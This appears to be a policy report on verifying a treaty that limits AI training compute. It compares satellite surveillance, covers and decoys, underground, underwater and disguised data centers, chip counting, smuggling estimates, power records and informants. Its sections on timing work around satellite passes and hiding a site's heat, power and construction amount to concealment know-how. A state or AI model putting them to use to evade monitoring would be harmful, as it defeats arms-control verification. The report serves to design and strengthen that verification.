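| Hexagon, 1970s | 0.6–0.9 m | From daily to several days apart |
| Five US government satellites over India, 1998 | Secret | 13–15 a day |
| Vantor, 2026 | 30 cm | Up to 15 a day |
| Planet SkySat | 50 cm | Up to 10 a day |
| Planet Dove | 3 m | Once a day |
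| ICEYE radar, 2026 | 16 cm | Probably about two a day |

The figures for Vantor and SkySat are maximums, and cloud will spoil many of the pictures. The figures also apply only to places that analysts have already chosen to watch. Vantor can photograph 3.5 million square kilometers a day, so covering China once would take almost three days even if its satellites did nothing else. Its newest satellites photograph a strip only 10 kilometers wide, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, while Hexagon's strip was 685 kilometers wide. The Doves cover everything, but their resolution is better suited to detecting new construction than cooling fans.

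Satellite passes are still easy to predict. Litwintschik (2026), in *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*, found orbital data for 97 satellites on Planet's website. European Space Imaging's *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024) explains that most commercial satellites with very sharp cameras pass at around 10:30 a.m. local time. But four of Vantor's six newest satellites follow different orbits and pass at varying hours over places within 45 degrees of the equator, including Huawei's site at Horinger.

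An operator who can predict a satellite's pass also doesn't know where its camera will point. Customers can order a picture as late as 30 minutes before the satellite arrives, according to European Space Imaging's *The Potential of WorldView Legion for the Safety and Security in Europe* (2026). General Sozinov's scheme gave Soviet units at least a day's notice of each pass. An operator today could get the same notice, but would have to take precautions many times a day without knowing whether the satellite would photograph the site.

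A data center operator could time deliveries to avoid satellite passes, but photographs of the trucks would tell an analyst little anyway, because a trailer full of chips looks like any other trailer. One of Google's Omaha buildings might hold 45,000 chips, which would need 625 racks of 72 chips each, or about 63 truckloads at ten racks per truck. Each truck might be in view for less than an hour.

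*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips and would let inspectors watch. An unannounced delivery would then break the treaty, though a satellite picture of the truck would not prove the violation.

Timing is much less useful for hiding a data center's operation, because the halls, substation and cooling equipment are there on every pass. A thermal satellite that passes twice a day would have about 120 chances to image warm chillers during a 60-day training run. If the sky were clear for a third of them, analysts would have 40 images.

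An operator could cut the servers' load whenever a satellite passed over, much as Sozinov wanted radar crews to stop transmitting. This would waste computing time, and large transformers would stay warm for hours anyway. Local grid data would also show the sudden drops in demand, but the other side could use the data only if the treaty gave it access.

Short training runs are a different matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is concerned with the use of thousands of chips for several months, but the draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. The time a run takes is:

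t = C / (N × r × u)

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of chips, r is each chip's top speed and u is the fraction of that speed it achieves. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. With 100,000 of them at half speed:

t = 10²⁴ / (100,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 10,000 seconds

That is less than three hours, so a banned run could start and finish between two thermal passes even if no one planned it that way. Even on 10,000 chips, the run would take only a little over a day. Satellites could still find the building, but checking a limit this low would require monitoring the chips themselves, which the draft treaty requires.

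Satellite pictures also help only those who can get them. On 4 April 2026, during the war with Iran, Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region. Shakil (2026) reported that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same. The request was voluntary, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and Planet applied it to images taken since 8 March. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet's Middle East imagery returned three months later. In the meantime, researchers and smaller countries that relied on Planet lost their view of the region, while governments with their own satellites could keep watching.

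### Covers

A net over a silo looked suspicious partly because silos don't normally have roofs. A data hall always has a roof, which already hides the chips, the racks and any indoor chillers, so an additional cover would mainly hide the outdoor cooling equipment. That would prevent analysts from counting the units, measuring their fans or telling chillers from cooling towers.

At Horinger, Cottier and Bye relied on the cooling equipment to tell the AI buildings from the ordinary ones. If Huawei had covered that equipment, a power estimate based only on building size could have been wrong by a factor of ten, because AI servers use so much more power in the same space. When the equipment is visible, Epoch AI's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4.

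Analysts would still have other evidence, such as substations. At xAI's Colossus site, substation capacities gave a closer estimate of the power than the cooling equipment did, although the Federation of American Scientists notes that one 150-megawatt substation was supplying 142 megawatts. Analysts knew those capacities because the local utility had published them, which a secretive government would not do. They also can't use substations to measure power from turbines on the site.

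A cover can't be airtight, because the heat still has to leave. The heat that air carries through each square meter of opening is:

q = ρ c v ΔT

As before, ρ and c are the density and heat capacity of air, and ΔT is how much the air warms, while v is the speed of the air through the opening. At 2.5 meters per second and 15°C of warming, q is about 45 kilowatts per square meter. Removing 100 megawatts of heat would therefore take about 2,200 square meters of outlet openings, roughly a third of a soccer field, and a similar area of inlets. An analyst who could measure the openings could put a rough upper limit on the site's power. Warm air blowing against a cover would also heat it, which might show in a thermal image.

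A 100-megawatt site that relied on cooling towers would evaporate about 3,500 cubic meters of water a day, more than an Olympic swimming pool holds. Analysts could look for the pipeline, wells or river intake that supplied the site, and for vapor rising from the towers in cold weather.

Satellites may also photograph the equipment before anyone covers it. The Federation of American Scientists says builders install cooling equipment near the end of construction, after the roof and walls, in projects that usually take 18 to 30 months. A photograph taken then would still be useful after the equipment was covered, just as early photographs of a Soviet excavation were.

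The physical limits on covers are well established, but it is harder to judge why someone put one up. Operators may cover equipment to reduce noise or keep it out of the sun, and the Federation of American Scientists gives both noise and heat as reasons for putting substations indoors. A new roof over a destroyed building at Iran's Isfahan nuclear site is a recent example of the difficulty. Al Jazeera's *US satellite firm Planet Labs announces blackout on war on Iran images* (2026) includes a satellite photograph of the roof from 1 February, but the photograph doesn't show whether Iran built it to hide work or to keep out the rain.

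AI companies also have a commercial reason for secrecy, because their competitors can use satellite pictures to follow construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies data center analysis based partly on such pictures. If honest companies often cover their equipment, a cover is only weak evidence of cheating. Covers were weak evidence in the Soviet case too, because the Soviet armed forces were habitually secretive.

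### Decoys and exaggerated capacity

An empty data hall would be an expensive decoy, though leaving out the chips would save more than 70 percent of the cost of a working hall. If the building, power supply and cooling cost $10 million per megawatt, a 79-megawatt hall like those at Omaha would cost $790 million without chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the 65,000 that the hall could run would cost another $2 billion.

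An empty hall would also be cold. Heating it enough to look busy to a thermal satellite would take about 690,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost about $40 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. Builders already use electric heaters to test the cooling in new halls before the servers arrive, so warm chillers show that a hall is using electricity, but not that it contains chips. Parked cars show only that people are at the site. An inspector inside the building could tell in minutes whether it contains chips.

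A state breaking a limit on computing would seem to have little reason to use such a decoy, because it would look like extra capacity to the other side, just as a dummy silo would have looked like an extra launcher under SALT.

A decoy might be more useful for wasting inspections. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites) a year in each country. If one secret data center were among 100 equally suspicious buildings, inspectors choosing 20 at random would have a 20 percent chance of visiting it within a year. But building the other 99 as decoys, at $790 million each, would cost about $78 billion. Warehouses and factories that happen to look suspicious could use up the inspections at no cost to the state.

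Decoy equipment would be much cheaper than a whole decoy hall. A few extra cooling towers could inflate an outside estimate of a site's power, but making the site look larger would not help hide a violation. Ordinary spare towers, which Google may have at Omaha, would also inflate the estimate.

Exaggerating capacity makes more sense when there is no limit to break. A company may want to impress investors and customers, and a government may want to look stronger than it is, as the Soviet Union did with its bombers in the 1950s. A government could also gain from exaggerating before negotiations if the treaty set each country's limit as a share of its existing capacity.

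A company can exaggerate its progress through a press release alone. The Federation of American Scientists thinks Khazna may have timed its premature claim about steel structures at Ajman to make the project look ahead of schedule. Satellites are good at exposing this kind of exaggeration because their images show when a building is unfinished, but they are much worse at showing that a finished building is half empty.

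### Writing a concealment ban for data centers

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues copies the 1972 rule on interference and deliberate concealment almost word for word. Unlike the SALT texts, it defines national technical means and names satellites, aircraft and thermal imaging.

The definition also includes "cyber" capabilities, which creates a problem that SALT didn't have. If one government hacks into another's data centers to check on them, ordinary computer security could count as interference. The draft protects only methods that a country uses in line with international law, but governments disagree about when such hacking is legal.

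The draft treaty leaves out SALT's exemption for current practices. Its promise to protect commercial secrets covers only how the treaty organization handles information it receives, and doesn't give companies the right to hide anything from satellites. A government could therefore complain about indoor chillers or the standard Amazon buildings with no visible fans. The other side would probably answer that the design had nothing to do with the treaty and so was not deliberate concealment. The two governments would then be arguing about motive, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the Minuteman shelters.

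Adding the exemption would protect those designs, but it would also let a state use them at every new site. Showing whether a cover was new would at least be easier than in 1972, because both governments could check daily pictures of the whole land surface to see how a site looked when they signed.

Governments owned the silos and submarines that SALT limited, while companies own most AI data centers. The draft's training limits expressly apply to companies as well as governments, but its ban on concealment mentions only what "each Party" does, so a company that hid its chillers from competitors might not be violating the ban.

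It would probably be better to keep the general ban and add a specific rule, as SALT II did for shelters over silos. The rule could forbid covers that prevent others from counting outdoor cooling units at a declared site, whatever the owner's reason, and require owners to report the capacity of indoor units. Companies would give up little secrecy, since Epoch AI already publishes counts of outdoor units for many large sites, and the models, data and code would stay private.

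Even a well-written ban would help only with large sites. Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, less reliable at 1,000, and of no use at 100. Their treaty would require countries to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centers.

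The draft provides for continuous on-site monitoring at declared sites, so a cover would matter less there. The ban would be most useful at an undeclared site, where a government could object to a suspicious cover before it had proof of chips underneath. The accused country would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain within five days. The SCC, by comparison, usually met only a few times a year.

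If the explanation was unconvincing, the next step would be a challenge inspection, which the draft allows only if every member of an executive council agrees. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it.

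## Underground, underwater and disguised AI sites

Inspectors can ask to see a suspicious building only if someone has noticed it. A government that wanted to train AI in secret might therefore try to hide the whole site, not just its chillers. Researchers have discussed putting a site underground, on the seabed or inside an ordinary factory, and splitting it into many small sites. No secret AI data center seems to have been publicly confirmed, so the estimates below rest on physics, what is known about ordinary data centers, and guesses about what a government would pay.

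| | Traces of building it | Traces of running it | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground | Rock heaps and tunnel entrances, or new work at an old mine | Warm air or water, a large power supply, vibration | High if newly dug, lower in an existing mine |
| Underwater | Shipyard work, cable-laying ships | Little heat at the surface, a faint hum, repair ships | Probably the highest, with long delays |
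| Inside ordinary industry | Little that is unusual | Electricity use that doesn't match the factory's output | Probably the lowest |
| Split into small sites | Many small projects | Little at each site, heavy data traffic between them | Somewhat more than one large site |

### Underground

Companies already run ordinary data centers in old mines. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in western Norway occupies a former olivine mine beside a fjord, and its operator advertises room for more than 200 megawatts. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100 chips would need about 150 megawatts, including their servers and network, so a mine can be big enough for a large AI site.

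Digging new halls for a 150-megawatt site would leave about 225,000 cubic meters of rubble, assuming 5-meter ceilings and Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 2,000 square meters for 10 megawatts. The halls would cover roughly 30,000 square meters, and miners would remove 150,000 cubic meters of solid rock, which takes up more space once broken. Yamantau may have needed nine times as much digging, and the United States found it. Using an existing mine would avoid most of the digging, as India's old shafts did in 1998.

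The operator still has to remove the heat from the site, because the surrounding rock can't absorb it fast enough. A 60-day training run at 150 megawatts would release about 7.8 × 10¹⁴ joules. Absorbing that much heat with a temperature rise of 20°C would take about 18 million cubic meters of rock. But in 60 days heat penetrates only about 2.6 meters into the walls. For halls of this size, that is roughly 250,000 cubic meters of rock, less than 2 percent of the volume needed.

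Removing the heat with air that warms by 15°C would take about 8,250 cubic meters of air a second. Even at 10 meters per second, the air would need outlets with a total area of 825 square meters, equal to about 20 tunnels 8 meters wide and 5 meters high. The site would also need inlets of about the same total area.

Water can carry the same heat in a much smaller volume than air. A flow of about 3.6 cubic meters a second would be enough if it warmed by 10°C. Lefdal uses cold water from its fjord. Analysts could look for an intake, a pumping station and a warm outflow, which might keep part of a river or lake free of ice in winter. Teague and colleagues cite a study that used satellites to follow warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, though that plant generated about 5,900 megawatts. The need for water also narrows the search to mines near a river, a large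 lake or the sea.

A 150-megawatt supply usually means a high-voltage line and a substation. Generating the power on site would avoid the line but add heat. A gas plant that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity would release another 225 megawatts of heat, partly as hot exhaust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A reactor needs no fuel deliveries for years, but it would release roughly twice as much heat as electricity.

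Seismic sensors might pick up vibration from pumps and fans underground. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is especially useful where cameras can't see, but an operator could dampen the vibration. The sensors also have to be close to the site, so they could help confirm a suspicion about a particular mountain but not search a whole country.

As at Yamantau, a lack of ore shipments could suggest that a supposed mine is something else. If the site used 150 megawatts and shipped nothing, analysts would have good reason to ask for an inspection, though they still wouldn't know whether it held AI chips.

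### Underwater

The underwater data centers built so far are tiny by AI standards. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. The capsule used 240 kilowatts, so a 150-megawatt site would need 625 times as much power. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan and a 2.3-megawatt module near Shanghai that is not completely submerged.

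Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a large model in capsules on the seabed. For 100,000 H100s, they estimated a total load of 150 to 200 megawatts, with the higher figure for newer chips. The site would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Cooling is easier than on land, and they see no great difficulty in supplying the power, since existing submarine cables carry much more.

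They then asked how fast the sea must move past the capsules to keep the surface from warming noticeably. The minimum speed of the current is:

u = Q / (c × ΔT × w × h)

Here Q is the heat released, c is the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of seawater by one degree, ΔT is the warming, w is the width of the site across the current, and h is the depth of water that the heat mixes into. With 200 megawatts, 0.3°C of warming, a width of 100 meters and a mixing depth of 10 meters:

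u = 200,000,000 / (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 m/s

That is about 0.6 kilometers an hour, and coastal currents are usually faster. The calculation uses 0.3°C because sea temperatures naturally vary by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins. Its other assumptions make detection easier than it would probably be in practice. For example, if the site were 300 meters wide, a current of 0.06 meters per second would be enough.

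Tides complicate this, because in many places the current nearly stops several times a day. In an hour of still water, 200 megawatts would warm the top 10 meters by about 1°C above the most compact site, but only about 0.2°C above the most spread-out one. To detect this, a satellite would have to pass at the right time, and the compact site would fill only about two of Landsat's 100-meter pixels. Calm lakes and inlets would be riskier for the operator. Teague and colleagues calculate that a 150-megawatt site would raise the temperature there by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when warm surface water mixes less with the colder water below.

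Sound might reveal more than heat. Electrical transformers running on alternating current hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and an underwater microphone might detect the site from 5 to 20 kilometers away. A country's territorial sea extends about 22 kilometers from its coast, so the microphone would probably have to be inside those waters. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms make similar sounds, and a single offshore wind turbine can be louder than the whole site. A small underwater drone could use sonar to produce images of the capsules, but an alert navy might notice it.

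Maintenance is the biggest obstacle for the operator of an underwater site. If 100,000 chips failed at the same rate as the 16,384 in Meta's training run, there would be about 47 unexpected interruptions a day. A software restart fixes some of them, but technicians often have to reseat or clean the optical connectors between servers. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers in Natick, Microsoft's underwater data center, failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. But Natick had no GPUs, and Microsoft left failed servers switched off. In a large training run the chips depend on one another, so the operator would need a lot of spare equipment or regular visits by ship.

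Those visits might be visible, and the construction would almost certainly be visible to anyone watching. The capsules are pressure vessels like submarine hulls, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables that a large site needs. Most of these ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has stopped. Teague and colleagues conclude that building an underwater site would be much easier to detect than operating it.

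A state could finish laying the cable to an underwater data center before an agreement took effect, or lay it as if for an offshore wind farm. The researchers still think a government hiding a data center would more likely put it underground or in an industrial building, where technicians can reach the servers.

### Inside ordinary industry

Amrom Katz of Rand thought American satellites would miss Soviet weapons hidden in a factory. Teague and colleagues make a similar point about AI. Ordinary trucks can deliver servers to an industrial building, and staff arriving each morning would not attract attention. An industrial building also costs less than tunnels or underwater capsules.

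Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centers are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if nobody tries to hide them. They think monitors can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

There is little evidence for these numbers. The lower one is based on Clymer's small test of a classifier. The upper one is a judgment, and Koopmanschap and Barten say active concealment needs more research. Katz's proposed contest, in which searchers try to find data centers that hiders have disguised, would be a better test.

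Analysts could also compare what a factory uses with what it makes. Suppose someone hid a 150-megawatt data center in an aluminum smelter, where heavy electricity use is normal. Smelting a ton of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so over a year that electricity would have made:

150 MW × 8,760 h / 14 MWh per ton ≈ 94,000 tons

The smelter would also need about 180,000 tons less raw material than smelters normally need for the amount of electricity it uses. An analyst with its electricity records could check whether too few trains or ships were arriving. A government could falsify the records, but it would have to keep several sets of false figures consistent.

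### Split into small sites

A developer can train one model in several data centers at once if the links between them are fast enough. Google trained an early version of Gemini this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers 100,000 H100 chips split among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. According to the report, a state could probably hide each site. It suggests a state would accept a 30 percent increase in training costs, though that figure is only illustrative.

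More sites also mean more chances for someone to find one. If monitors had a 10 percent chance of finding each site and the chances were independent, the chance of finding at least one of 20 would be:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

But as with Katz's 500 factories, the chances of detecting each site would not be independent if every site used the same disguise. If monitors saw through the disguise at one site, they might quickly find the others.

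Splitting the training run across several sites creates another trace. Chips in a single data center exchange most of their data on an internal network that outsiders can't see, but separate sites have to send much of it over long-distance cables. An intelligence agency might notice this traffic without being able to read it, but only if it had access to the cables.

### Counting chips

Every hidden data center needs chips, and few companies make them. If monitors know how many chips exist, they can limit how many could be in secret sites:

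Hidden chips ≤ chips made − chips located − chips scrapped

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's figures to estimate how large a secret data center could be. They report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, probably counted in H100-equivalents, to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million. That would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret data center, assuming all the untraced chips were in one place.

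The limit is less reliable than it looks, because a chip's owner can be known even when its location isn't. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that its ownership data doesn't show which country the chips are in. A government could order a well-known company to move its chips to a secret site, and the chips would still count as traced. Epoch AI has located only about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

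The totals are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction to a mistake that had inflated the count for "Other" owners by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the world total. The mistake was as large as the number of chips Koopmanschap and Barten thought might be missing. To rule out a secret site of 100,000 H100-equivalents in a world total of 20 million, the count would have to be accurate to 0.5 percent. The figures also leave out chips that suppliers haven't sold, and can include chips weeks or months before anyone installs them. American analysts had a similar problem with SS-20 missiles in storage.

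According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped chips for Google with the computing power of 2 million H100s. As the world total grows, a 5 percent error in it represents more chips every year.

Many chips can escape government controls through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations account for almost 300,000, though not all of those chips necessarily reached China.

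The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI assumed 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate estimate, based on how many dealers in China sell the chips and how many chips they sell, gave a similar total. American analysts likewise didn't know what share of Soviet concealment they had detected.

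Comparing records can help find hidden AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia checked the company's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it.

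Smuggled chips may not be in large secret sites. Dealers told reporters about orders of 200 to 300 chips, and one described an order for 2,000. A government could still collect chips from many orders in one place.

An agreement would make counting easier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking random samples of chips throughout their lives. Suppose a government declared 2 million chips but had moved 100,000 of them to a secret site. If inspectors asked to see 60 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one would be missing is:

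1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

This works only for chips that the government has declared, which would exclude smuggled ones. But if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the undeclared stock could not grow, and they would only have to search for undeclared chips made before the agreement began.

### Power records, inspections and informants

Electricity records can show a large load that hardly changes between day and night. A data center drawing 10 megawatts stands out from offices and shops but not from factories that run around the clock, and one drawing 0.1 megawatts resembles millions of ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten note that monitors need the utility's cooperation, and that a site with its own generators wouldn't appear in the records.

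They see power records mainly as a check on satellite images. If each method independently had a 50 percent chance of finding a site, the two together would have a 75 percent chance. Hiding the cooling equipment doesn't change the site's electricity bill. On-site generators would keep the site's power use out of the records but produce hot exhaust that satellites could detect.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats inspections as a supplement, because someone first has to identify a suspicious site. Clues could come from satellite images, news reports, social media posts or the records of companies that supply specialized data center equipment.

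The same study relies more on information from people. A treaty could let workers talk regularly to inspectors, protect their anonymity and reward them for reporting a violation. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, and intelligence agencies could recruit their own sources. These methods work for underground, underwater and disguised sites because people have to build all of them, and more elaborate sites usually involve more people who know about them.

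The study counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 200 people each independently had a 1 percent chance of revealing a secret project, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87 percent. With 30 people, it would be 26 percent. A government could lower the chance of a leak by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. The study also warns that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

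The Soviet biological weapons program is a discouraging precedent, because it employed thousands of people for some 15 years before a defector revealed its real scale. Many workers may not have known what the program was for, and those who did had no safe way to tell a foreign inspector. The meetings the study proposes would give them one, but only if the government allowed the meetings and didn't hide the workers as well.

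### How realistic a secret site would be

Researchers disagree mainly about how much a determined government could hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the most pessimistic assessment of finding buildings. It says that secretly supplying hundreds of megawatts to computing spread across several sites would be hard but feasible for a state, and therefore recommends tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden sites to fail before controls on new chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a more hopeful assessment, because a secret site would have to escape informants and chip checks as well as satellites. However, it acknowledges that nobody has properly tested many of the technical methods.

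Whether a government could hide a frontier AI site depends partly on what counts as one. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents was the largest in the world in September 2024, but Epoch AI reports that the record has since doubled every seven months. Its comparison of Horinger with Colossus 2 implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A secret site of that size would need about a gigawatt of power and almost twice as many chips as smugglers probably brought into China through 2025. A government probably could not hide it for long.

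A much smaller site could still break an agreement. A site with 100,000 H100s running at half their top speed could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, roughly 500 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Even 10,000 H100s could reach roughly 50 times the limit in that time.

Small sites may also become more capable over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about two thirds each year. If that continued under an agreement, then in a little over two years 100,000 H100s could match what Colossus 2 can do today. A limit on algorithm research might slow this, but satellites couldn't check whether anyone was following the limit.
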